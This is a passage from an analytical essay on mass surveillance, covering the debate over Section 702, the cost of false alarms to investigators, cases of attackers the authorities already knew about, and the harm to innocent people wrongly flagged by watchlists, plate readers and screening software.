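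### Section 702 and its critics

Section 702 is the American programme with the strongest official support. It covers the calls and emails of targeted foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general rules once a year, but NSA analysts choose each target for the intelligence they expect to gain. American companies must then hand over that person's communications.

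According to Anderson, the Oversight Board found in 2014 that the programme had helped the government understand terrorist organisations and discover and disrupt plots it had not known about. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from the programme, and the share had risen every year. The email that exposed the 2009 New York subway plot also came from it.

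The Board reviewed the programme again in 2023 and still considered it valuable. A three-to-two majority also found serious privacy risks and recommended that officials get the court's approval before reading the results of a search for an American's communications.

These findings only weakly support bulk collection in general. The Board was not surprised that Section 702 produced a lot of information, because analysts have a reason for choosing each target. The program's successes mainly show the value of watching selected people, which critics such as Jonas and Harper had already recommended.

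Whether Section 702 counts as bulk collection depends partly on the definition. Anderson thought it was very similar to GCHQ's use of strong selectors, which British law treats as a bulk power because GCHQ must briefly copy all the traffic on a cable to find the messages it wants. The Oversight Board described Section 702 as targeted because the government keeps the communications of particular people.

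Critics still call the Section 702 programme mass surveillance, including Guariglia (2026), writing for the digital-rights group EFF in *The 702 Ultimatum*. The targets need not be suspected of wrongdoing, and the database also includes their conversations with Americans. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, argues that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. This objection would apply even if the NSA never chose a wrong target, so evidence that the programme catches terrorists does not rebut it.

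### What courts and legislatures have decided

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on British bulk interception in May 2021, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. It accepted that bulk interception was valuable for finding threats to national security, and held that the right to privacy does not forbid it outright. The court concentrated on the safeguards, and the EU's Court of Justice later took the same approach to passenger records.

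The judges thought bulk interception intruded further on privacy at each stage, from the first copying of messages to an analyst's examination of one person's communications. They therefore required "end-to-end safeguards", including independent approval at the start and independent supervision and review afterwards. Britain's old system violated the rights to privacy and free expression. Ministers, not an independent body, had approved the warrants. Applications did not have to describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

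The ruling concerned the law as it stood before 2016. By the time of the ruling, Parliament had passed the Investigatory Powers Act, which included all four bulk powers and required a judge to approve warrants. Parliament amended the Act in 2024, keeping the powers and loosening the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

The issue has been less settled in the United States. Congress had extended Section 702 only until April 2026. That month, lawmakers who wanted stronger protections held out for a rule requiring the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' communications. Guariglia (2026) reports in *Keep Pushing* that they won a ten-day postponement. Further short extensions moved the deadline to 12 June.

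Both chambers then failed to extend the law again. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate. The House rejected a short extension on 11 June, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) describes, and the law expired for the first time. Privacy was only part of the reason. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) had warned that the uproar over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting head of national intelligence could also sink the vote. The lapse is therefore poor evidence that Congress had come to think the programme useless.

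The lapse did not necessarily stop the surveillance at once. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) notes disagreement about what a lapse means in practice. Earlier versions of the law allowed collection to continue after the law expired, until the court's latest annual approval ran out.

The law had still not been renewed in late November 2026. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to revive it through the annual defence bill before January, when a new Democratic majority that would probably want reforms takes over. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are leading the push for an early renewal.

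## What false alarms cost investigators

The fourth step in the argument from false alarms is that investigating them uses time and staff needed for real threats. How much this matters depends on how long each false alarm takes to dismiss and what the investigators would otherwise have been doing.

### How many investigators the alerts would need

Taipale's hypothetical system produces 302,994 alerts. If an investigator needs ten hours to resolve each one, resolving them all would take about 3 million hours, or a year's work for some 1,750 people, of whom only about 17 would be investigating actual terrorists.

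The total depends heavily on the kind of check. In the table, physical surveillance means four or five officers watching someone around the clock for four weeks, which takes about 3,000 officer-hours.

| Check on every alert | Time per alert | Total hours | Investigators for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up in existing records | 10 minutes | 50,000 | 29 |
| Short investigation | 10 hours | 3 million | 1,750 |
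| Physical surveillance | 3,000 hours | 909 million | 525,000 |

A large police agency could spare 29 people, but no country could find half a million surveillance officers. An agency can save time by starting with the quickest check, the look-up. Suppose it clears 90 per cent of the innocent people and wrongly clears 10 per cent of the terrorists. About 32,700 alerts would remain, and spending ten hours on each would take 189 investigators. The two stages together would need about 220 people instead of 1,750, but they would miss 300 terrorists whom the system had flagged.

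### When an alert is worth pursuing

A simple rule from decision theory is that investigators should pursue an alert if

chance that the alert is correct × harm prevented if it is > cost of the check

Suppose an investigator's time costs $100 an hour and finding a terrorist prevents $1 million of harm on average. It would then be worth spending up to $10,000, or 100 hours, checking an alert with a 1 per cent chance of being correct. Nobody knows the true average harm, but it could be far below the cost of a major attack, because many people who support terrorist groups only send money or never act at all.

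| Check | Cost | Lowest chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up in existing records | $17 | 0.002% |
| Short investigation | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Physical surveillance | $300,000 | 30% |

A 1 per cent chance easily justifies the ten-minute look-up, and even the ten-hour investigation, but not four weeks of surveillance. If the look-up has a likelihood ratio of 90, like the best second test in the earlier example of staged screening, a positive result raises the chance from 1 per cent to about 47 per cent, which is enough to justify surveillance.

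The harm prevented should include only what investigators would not have prevented anyway. The FBI found that 1.2 per cent of the Stellarwind leads it sampled made a significant contribution, so its finding is more useful for this calculation than a precision figure would be.

Some defenders of mass screening argue that preventing one attack would justify any number of checks. If finding a terrorist prevented $100 million of harm, the rule would indeed justify surveillance of anyone with more than a 0.3 per cent chance of being a terrorist. That would include all 302,994 people in Taipale's example, but there would not be enough officers to watch them.

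When investigators' time is limited, checking one lead leaves less time for others. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours. If it spends ten hours on each of 100 alerts, of which 1 per cent are correct, it can expect to find one terrorist. If it spends the same time on 100 tips from informants, of which 5 per cent are correct, it can expect to find five. The more harm each terrorist might do, the worse it would be to choose the alerts, so high stakes are a reason to follow the best leads first rather than to follow every lead.

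The argument also leaves out the innocent people whom investigators check. Any harm to them, from an awkward interview to lasting suspicion, should count against the rule.

### Complaints from the FBI

The best-known evidence of overload comes from the New York Times' *Spy Agency Data After Sept. 11 Led F.B.I. to Dead Ends* (2006), the article that prompted Schneier's remark about false alarms. More than a dozen current and former officials described the leads the NSA sent the FBI after September 2001. Hundreds of agents had to check thousands of tips a month, and virtually all led to dead ends or innocent Americans. One former official recalled tracing a number to a schoolteacher and closing the case. Agents joked that a new batch of tips meant more "calls to Pizza Hut". Officials also said that checking the tips took agents away from counterterrorism work they considered more productive.

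The article does not give exact numbers, but if 300 agents had worked full-time on 3,000 tips a month, each tip would have taken about 14 hours. One problem was that the tips lacked detail, as field agents also told the inspector general. A former prosecutor recalled hearing only that someone had been in touch with a "suspected" al-Qaeda operative, and wondering what "suspected" meant. The NSA eventually began ranking its tips from 1 to 3, but field offices still found them unproductive.

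The FBI caused some of this burden itself. The prosecutor said no trained investigator would normally have pursued such leads further, "but after 9/11, you had to". Mueller took the same view.

The article is less damning than Schneier's summary, in which every tip was a false alarm. Officials agreed that the NSA's work played a role in the arrest of two men in Albany in 2004, and some thought it might have helped in cases in Portland and Minneapolis. All the critics were anonymous, and several acknowledged that they might not have known about arrests or intelligence work abroad that resulted from the programme. Rivalry between the agencies may also have influenced their views.

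Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, was not surprised that the FBI found the tips a lot of work for a little information, but he asked the critics, "Have you got anything better?" This is the right question, because the decision rule is to compare a lead with the alternatives. The FBI officials thought they did, because they already knew from other sources about most of the potential terrorists the tips identified. But the article has no figures on how much agents achieved per hour with each kind of lead.

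Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept describe a related problem. A secret British report from 2010 warned that MI5 was collecting significantly more data than it could fully use, and might therefore miss life-saving intelligence it already held. In an internal NSA article, an employee worried about "analysis paralysis", in which staff struggle to choose the best of endless possibilities.

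False alarms are a different problem from too much data, because they take up analysts' time and unopened messages don't. Unread data can still be a sign that an agency would gain more from extra analysts, or better ways of choosing what to read, than from collecting more.

### Attackers whom the authorities already knew

Many critics argue that overload causes agencies to miss attacks. They point out that the authorities often knew about an attacker beforehand, so the problem was not a lack of data. This could mean that investigators had too many leads to follow, or that they chose badly among them.

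The two explanations are hard to separate, because false alarms do more damage when an agency is bad at ranking its leads. Suppose a team can check 100 leads a month and receives 100, ten of which are real. It finds all ten. If new software then adds 900 false alarms and the team picks 100 of the 1,000 leads at random, it will find only one real threat on average. If it can rank the leads well enough to get eight of the real ones into the top 100, it will find eight.

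An agency that knew of an attacker may also have been less able to prevent the attack than it seems. Suppose it has investigated 20,000 people over the years and closed their cases, and five of them later carry out attacks. Newspapers could truthfully report that the agency had known about all five. But before the attacks, each of the 20,000 had only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being a future attacker, and watching them all for four weeks would have required about 35,000 officers.

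#### September 2001

The search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 2001 hijackers, is an example of a badly ranked lead. The government put him and another future hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, on a watchlist on 24 August 2001. Jonas and Harper recount that the FBI gave the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The lead was marked "routine", so the agent had 30 days to open a case and make some effort to find him. The attacks came 18 days after the two men were put on the watchlist. Jonas and Harper think a private investigator could have found them from public records, and they blame the failure on a lack of focus.

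*A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examines another warning the FBI received, from Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix. In a memo of 10 July 2001, Williams suggested that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American aviation colleges so that they could later attack civil aviation. He named several people under investigation in Arizona and asked headquarters to look into the theory. He marked the memo "routine" because he knew of no specific threat, and he expected a reply to take at least a couple of months because headquarters had few people for such work.

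The FBI's system for handling leads made delay likely. Williams's office did not enter the memo into the computer system until 27 July. The default deadline for a lead was 60 days, which in this case would have been 25 September. The system did not notify employees of new leads, so they had to check for them. An administrative assistant could assign a lead without a supervisor seeing it, and whoever closed it did not have to record what they had done. The FBI later acknowledged that it should have analysed the memo and shared it with other agencies and its own field offices, but had done neither before the attacks.

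Government Executive's *Agencies failed to grasp pre-Sept. 11 terrorist threat, lawmakers find* (2003) quotes a congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks, which found that agencies overlooked some significant information in a "vast stream of data". The inquiry also found that they did not recognise the significance of other information, so they did not pass it on. They could not have connected some of the remaining information to the hijackers without help from foreign governments. The first failure fits the claim that agencies had too much data, but the second was a mistake of judgment that could have happened with much less.

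#### Fort Hood

The shooting at Fort Hood, a Texas army base, is the strongest evidence that investigators are overloaded. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people there. Eleven months earlier he had written to Anwar al-Awlaki, an extremist preacher whom the FBI was investigating, to ask whether a Muslim soldier who attacked fellow soldiers would be a martyr.

An agent and an analyst in San Diego reviewed about 70 of the preacher's communications a day, sometimes more than 130. emptywheel's *It’s Not Just Whether Nidal Hasan’s Emails Stuck Out*, a blog post about the official review of the case, reports that the analyst called this a "crushing volume" and that Hasan's correspondence made up a quarter of 1 per cent of what they read.

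Even so, the San Diego team noticed Hasan's first message and sent a lead to the FBI's Washington office in January 2009. A supervisor there took nearly 50 days to assign it. The officer who received it waited another 90 days, until the day it was due, and then dealt with it in four hours. He read Hasan's army file, which praised his research on Islam, and concluded that the messages were part of that research. He did not interview Hasan or search for later messages, though by then Hasan had sent several more, including offers of money, and the preacher had replied twice. A few days after the assessment, Hasan sent another message in which he seemed to accept suicide bombing in some circumstances. The San Diego team read all these later messages but did not connect them with the lead.

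The official reviewers called the assessment "belated, incomplete, and rushed". They listed workload first among the main reasons, followed by the lack of firm deadlines, poor training on the FBI's databases and limited access to army records. Yet elsewhere they wrote that they could not assess the role workload had played. The long delays suggest that the office had too much to do, but the decision not to interview Hasan was a mistake of judgment, made after someone had read the lead.

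A separate intelligence review covered Fort Hood and the attempted airliner bombing on Christmas Day 2009. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*, the review's explanations included human error, unclear responsibilities, and computer systems that were bad at helping analysts find relevant reports in "a sea of fragmentary data".

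The Fort Hood case is evidence that overload can delay an important lead. But San Diego's backlog came from watching one known extremist, the kind of surveillance that critics of bulk collection usually recommend, rather than from screening a whole population.

#### Bondi Beach

In December 2025, attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, reports that ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, had investigated one of the alleged attackers, Naveed Akram, for six months in 2019 because of his association with a supporter of the Islamic State group.

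It is too early to say why ASIO did not prevent the attack. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026) made 14 recommendations in April, five of which are confidential. Open Forum's *More questions than answers* reports that the commission found no gap in the law that had impeded the agencies. The commission left for later hearings whether the agencies had failed to identify or act on intelligence. It also found that counter-terrorism's share of intelligence funding had declined significantly between 2020 and 2025, which suggests that capacity may have been part of the problem.

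Xinhua's *Australia facing unprecedented number of terror threats* (2026) reports that Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, thinks even a "vast army" of counter-terrorism officers might not find someone who had become radicalised online. He also said that counter-terrorism funding rose after the government raised the threat level in 2024 and kept rising in the months before the attack.

No inquiry into these cases found that investigators missed an attacker because they were busy with false alarms from mass screening, and the FBI officials who complained about the NSA's leads did not name such a case. Such a case would be hard to prove, since an agency would have to know what its investigators would have done with the time they spent on false alarms. The evidence that false alarms waste investigators' time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they have caused any particular attack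 to succeed.

### How often to check the same people

An agency must also decide how to divide its checks between people who seem dangerous and everyone else. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press showed that concentrating checks heavily on people who seem dangerous can be inefficient. He considered random security checks, such as those at airports, where officials do not know whom their colleagues have already checked and so may check the same innocent person many times.

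Suppose that exactly one person in a population of *N* is an attacker, and that any check on that person will reveal it. Write *p* for the probability that a given person is the attacker, and *q* for the probability that the next check falls on that person. If the person is the attacker, it will take 1 ÷ *q* checks on average to find them. The average over everyone who might be the attacker is

average number of checks = sum of (*p* ÷ *q*) over all *N* people

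If officials check people at random, *q* is 1 ÷ *N* for everyone, and the average is *N*. If they check people in proportion to their risk, *q* equals *p*, so each term in the sum is 1 and the average is again *N*. Checking in proportion to risk is therefore no better on average than checking at random, even if officials know everyone's risk perfectly.

The reason is that officials keep rechecking the same high-risk innocent people. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are each nine times as likely as the others to be the attacker. The attacker is then equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk. If officials check people in proportion to risk, they need an average of 200 checks to find a high-risk attacker and 1,800 to find a low-risk one, for an overall average of 1,000.

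Press proved that the best method is to make *q* proportional to the square root of *p*, so that someone with nine times the risk gets three times as many checks. Moving a few checks from one person to another changes the average by an amount that depends on *p* ÷ *q*² for each of them. At the best division, this ratio must be equal for everyone, since otherwise moving some checks would improve the average. Therefore *q*² must be proportional to *p*.

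| Method | Share of checks on the high-risk group | Average checks to find a high-risk attacker | Average checks to find a low-risk attacker | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 25% | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Each person once, highest risk first | Depends when the search ends | 50 | 550 | 300 |

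The method in the last row is by far the best, but officials can use it only if they can list everyone, rank them and track whom they have checked. Press called it "authoritarian" because a government would have to summon its citizens in order of suspicion. Hoogstrate and Klaassen confirmed both results in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (2013) but criticised Press for stating his assumptions loosely.

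An investigator with a list of alerts is usually in the situation described in the last row. Agencies can record which people they have cleared, so Press's result doesn't give them a reason to spread their time more evenly across a ranked list. The result is more relevant to systems that repeatedly flag the same innocent people without a record of earlier checks.

The square-root rule may not even apply to airports. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, pointed out that an attacker with a bomb has to get past security only once, so officials should minimise the chance of missing the attacker on that occasion. They can do this by checking the highest-risk passengers first, until they run out of time. In Meng's example, one of 880 passengers is an attacker and officials can check 220. The attacker escapes 75 per cent of the time if officials choose at random, 34 per cent if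 they use the square-root rule, and 15 per cent if they start with the highest-risk passengers.

Meng also found that as officials get more chances to catch an attacker, the method that minimises the chance of escape approaches random checking. Officials are more likely to get many chances with someone who is still planning an attack than with someone carrying a bomb to the gate.

Checks sometimes clear an attacker, so even an agency with perfect records should check some people more than once. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that the next check should go to whoever is most likely to be the attacker and to be recognised as one. If a check catches 70 per cent of attackers, someone who passes it keeps 30 per cent of their original risk relative to unchecked people. A person who started with nine times the usual risk would still have 2.7 times the usual risk, so investigators should check that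 person again before anyone with the usual risk. If the person passes a second check, the figure falls to 0.81, and investigators should next check people with the usual risk.

All these calculations assume that officials know everyone's risk accurately and that those risks stay the same. Hasan's later messages should have raised the estimate of his risk, but nobody added them to the assessment. Burgess said that radicalised people are now turning to simple attacks with little or no warning, which gives investigators less time to notice that someone they once cleared has become dangerous.

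## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged

The fifth step in the argument from false alarms is that being flagged harms innocent people. How much it harms them depends mainly on what officials do next. Most of the air passengers German reviewers cleared in 2025 probably never knew that software had flagged them. But in 2004 an American lawyer spent two weeks in jail because of a single false fingerprint match.

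The number of false alarms is a poor measure of harm. Suppose one police force gets 1,000 false alerts a year, checks each against its records and stops only one in every 100 flagged drivers. Another force gets 100 false alerts and stops every flagged driver. The second force stops 100 innocent people a year, compared with ten for the first, despite having fewer false alarms.

### Silent checks and repeated stops

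The mildest consequence is a records check that the person never hears about. An official reads some personal data, finds an innocent explanation and closes the case, as the FBI did when it traced an NSA lead to a schoolteacher. The check may leave a record, which a later official might take as a sign of earlier suspicion.

A mistake on a watchlist can affect the same person repeatedly. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) lists three drivers in Colorado whom police stopped again and again because officers had mistakenly put their number plates on a list of wanted vehicles. Software that reads such a plate correctly will raise an alert every time the driver passes a camera, until someone corrects the list.

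### Drivers stopped because of their routes

American police also stop drivers who are not on any list, because of where they have been. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a programme that the Border Patrol started about a decade ago to catch smugglers and traffickers. Cameras record number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop a car. The officer finds a minor offence to justify the stop, such as an air freshener that blocks the driver's view. Driving on back roads, using a rental car or making a short trip to the border region can be enough to arouse suspicion.

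In 2022, Alek Schott made an overnight business trip from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, and stayed at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border. Federal agents noticed the trip, and the Border Patrol asked sheriff's deputies in Bexar County to stop him. According to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops*, the deputy who stopped him said he had drifted out of his lane, but dashcam footage later disproved this. Officers claimed a drug dog had reacted to the truck. They held Schott at the roadside for over an hour, searched the truck and found nothing.

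The data about Schott's trip was correct, but the mistake was to treat an ordinary business trip as a sign of smuggling. The deputy then gave a false reason for the stop. Tau and Burke could not find out exactly how the algorithm defines an odd route, and their account does not make clear whether software or an agent first flagged Schott.

Schott sued, and on 28 September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable, according to *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represented him. Putman's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the alleged traffic violation had not happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. A jury could reach that verdict without deciding whether police may target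 cars based on their routes.

Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo drives for a company that carries furniture, clothing and other belongings to families in Mexico. In February 2025 the Border Patrol asked police in Kingsville, Texas, to stop his truck. They searched it and found no contraband, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped an attempt to seize the money and the vehicle. The company's owner estimates he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

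Missing data can also make a person look suspicious. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip in September 2025. By her account, the officer said she had "suspicious travel patterns" and thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans, because his system had no record of her car there. She convinced him with a pamphlet from a whiskey museum she had visited. Stanley could not identify the system the officer used.

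Nobody has published reliable figures on how often such stops find anything. One former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that the programme had an 85 per cent success rate once he had learned which patterns to look for, which would mean police searched about one innocent driver for every six smugglers they caught. A former official from another part of the agency knew of no successful stop based solely on number-plate patterns. After searching Schott's truck, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which would mean nine innocent drivers searched for every smuggler caught.

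### Rahinah Ibrahim and the no-fly list

In January 2005 Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect studying for a doctorate at Stanford University, went to San Francisco airport to fly home with her teenage daughter. She was recovering from surgery and using a wheelchair. Her name was on the no-fly list, so police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials let her fly the next day, but the government revoked her visa later that month and she could not return to the United States.

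The software had matched her name correctly. The error dated from November 2004, when an FBI agent filled in a form to nominate her for government watchlists. The form asked him to mark the lists she should *not* be on, but he misread the instructions and put her on the no-fly list by mistake.

Ibrahim sued in 2006. The government fought the case for years, citing state secrets. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. By the trial that December, the government had conceded that she was not a threat. A federal judge ruled in her favour in January 2014, nine years after the police had handcuffed her, and ordered the government to correct its records.

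### Armed stops and wrongful jailing

Number-plate errors usually take much less time to discover, but the first few minutes can be dangerous. The Institute for Justice analysed 27 wrongful stops and arrests since 2018. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers had already pointed guns at innocent people before they realised their mistake. Its list has since grown, and these are some of the cases:

| Case | Main error | Source of the error | Consequence |
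|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood, Arkansas, 2026 | Camera misread a plate | Software | Officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby was in the car |
| Toledo, Ohio, 2024 | Camera read a 7 as a 2 | Software | Officers set a dog on the driver and jailed him for several hours |
| Hercules, California, 2018 | Police left a recovered rental car on the list | Data | Officers held the driver and his brother at gunpoint |
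| Española, New Mexico, 2023 | Officers entered the wrong information | Data | Officers held a teenager at gunpoint |
| San Diego, California, 2025 | Officers relied on a similar-looking car | Human decision | Police arrested three people and jailed one for nearly a month |

After an attempted carjacking, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo. They did not have its plate number, so they used software to search by make, model and colour. The software found a matching car, but it had been five miles away at the time of the crime.

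Camera misreadings accounted for only about a third of the 27 cases. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed them. The checks in Roseville showed that even a misreading does not have to lead to an armed stop.

The Institute found these cases in news reports and court records, so they are a poor guide to what happens after a typical false alert. A driver held at gunpoint is much more likely to make the news than one who gets a quick apology. The total is probably too low for the same reason. Oak Park, Illinois, was the only place the Institute found that regularly published its errors. In a typical reporting period there, police had to release the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the stops prompted by alerts.

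Wrongful stops also cost public money. A court brief from NYU Law (2026) cites a $1.9 million settlement with a black family in Colorado after police handcuffed children and held them at gunpoint. The brief attributes the 2020 stop to a misread plate. Press reports at the time said instead that the family's car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from another state. If so, the camera read the plate correctly, and police could have caught the mistake by glancing at the vehicle.

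### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, which searched a database of prints from tens of millions of people. The software returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was his, and two more agreed.

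The Spanish police told the FBI in April that they did not think the prints matched. The FBI stood by its conclusion, secretly searched Mayfield's home and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, which allowed it to hold him without charge. An independent expert appointed by the court also said the print was Mayfield's. On the same day, the Spanish police identified it as an Algerian man's. Mayfield left jail on 20 May, and the government later apologised and paid him $2 million.

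The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and mainly blamed the examiners. The software had worked as intended, finding similar prints for a person to compare. But, as with a long watchlist, searching so many prints made it likely that one would look confusingly like the print from Madrid. The examiners then reasoned in a circle, using Mayfield's clear prints to decide which details they could see in the blurred one.

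That several examiners agreed was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the later ones knew the first one's conclusion and could repeat his mistake. The inspector general found that Mayfield's religion played no part in the original identification, since the examiners did not know he was a Muslim. Learning this, and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case, probably made them slower to reconsider when the Spanish police objected.

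### Xinjiang, June 2017

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' visits to homes. Human Rights Watch examined the police app connected to it and found that officers had to report people for things like using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours or often leaving by the back door.

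In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese government documents, including a bulletin about the platform's results. According to the bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so 67 per cent of those flagged were detained. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabricated, but several experts who examined them judged them authentic.

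About ten million people lived in the area, so the platform flagged roughly one person in 400 in a single week. Officials acted on two alerts in three, but that figure measures how willing they were to detain people, not how accurately the platform identified dangerous ones. If a government treats praying or using a foreign messaging app as grounds for detention, the detentions will be unjust even if its software finds such people accurately. The main fault in Xinjiang was the policy, and more accurate software would not have corrected it.

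### Why secrecy prevents correction

Innocent people are often the first to know that an alert was wrong, but they can complain only if they know the alert exists. Police and Border Patrol agents call stops like Schott's "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops because the stops hide the tip that prompted them. Tau and Burke report that the deputy who stopped Schott used the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports to acknowledge a tip without revealing much about it. Former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its cameras.

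A driver who believes police stopped him for drifting out of his lane has no reason to ask about an algorithm. If the search finds nothing, the police may record only a traffic stop, so nobody counts a false alarm and the software's designers learn nothing from it. Schott's lawyers found out about the tip only because they sued and recovered messages the deputy had deleted from his phone.

Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, note that Finnish law keeps the workings of passenger-screening software secret, and that EU countries do not have to report their false-positive rates. Passengers find out that the software has flagged them only if someone stops them. They then have a right to an explanation, but officials can give it without disclosing the screening criteria.

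The Border Patrol's parent agency argued that releasing its records would help people avoid detection and put officers at risk. That is a good reason to hide camera locations or the exact definition of a suspicious route, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many drivers were stopped and what share of searches found contraband.

### Why heavier monitoring produces more false alarms

Some groups will suffer more false alarms than others even if the software applies the same rule to everyone. Pollanen illustrates this with two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. The software checks everyone against 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three. In the first neighbourhood, a person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each indicator. The second has more cameras and more recorded crime scenes, so the chance there is 2 per cent.

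People in the first neighbourhood match an average of 0.5 indicators, and those in the second match an average of two. By the Poisson formula, about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second match at least three indicators. The second neighbourhood therefore has 23 times as many false alarms, although its average number of matches is only four times as high.

Raising the threshold makes the inequality worse, as the same formula shows:

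| Matches needed | False alarms, lightly monitored area | False alarms, heavily monitored area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,400 | 32,300 | 23 |
| 4 | 175 | 14,300 | 82 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1,660 | About 1,200 |

The higher threshold benefits people in both areas because it produces far fewer false alarms. But nearly all the remaining false alarms affect people in the heavily monitored area.

With a threshold of three matches in the first area and six in the second, the two areas would have nearly equal numbers of false alarms, about 1,400 and 1,660. Pollanen concludes that only equal monitoring can make the outcomes equal and that adjusting thresholds cannot, which is true if everyone has the same threshold. An agency could justify different thresholds by pointing out that three matches are weaker evidence against someone who lives among cameras. But it would be treating identical records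 differently depending on where people live, which might be hard to defend in court, and it might miss more targets in the second area.

Pollanen's hypothetical neighbourhoods help explain who gets stopped on real roads. A search for quick trips to the border will mostly flag people who live or do business near it. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (2025), Stanley worries that software trained on criminal records could treat living in a heavily policed area as suspicious in itself. He has no evidence that Flock's software does this, because the company has not disclosed how it works.

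The inequality can also grow over time. According to the ACLU of Colorado (2025), police who stop one community more often create more records about it, and software trained on those records sends police back there. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but police search four times as many people in the first. They will find about four times as many offenders there, and a model trained on arrests will wrongly rate that area as having more crime.

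### People who are scanned but never flagged

Most people an agency screens never set off an alert. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in the Washington Post in December 2005 that collecting and processing data by machine cannot in itself invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought automated sifting protected privacy, since it kept most personal data from reaching an intelligence officer.

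If Posner is right that the loss of privacy begins when a person reads the data, that loss depends heavily on the number of false positives. The system in Taipale's example would then invade the privacy of at most the roughly 303,000 people it flags, not all 300 million it screens. A system with ten times the false-positive rate would invade the privacy of about ten times as many.

Schneier replied in 2014 that people don't mind undressing in front of a dog because it can't understand, remember or report what it sees. A surveillance computer can store what it scans, combine it with other records and report it to someone who can make an arrest. The person scanned may have no way of knowing whether that will happen. The European Court of Human Rights takes a position between these two views, holding that the intrusion grows at each stage.

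People who know about surveillance may change what they read and write, even if nobody ever flags them. In a 2016 paper, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. He reported a sudden drop of roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and no comparable drop for articles on less sensitive subjects. In a 2013 survey of more than 500 American writers by PEN, a writers' organisation, 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic because of surveillance.

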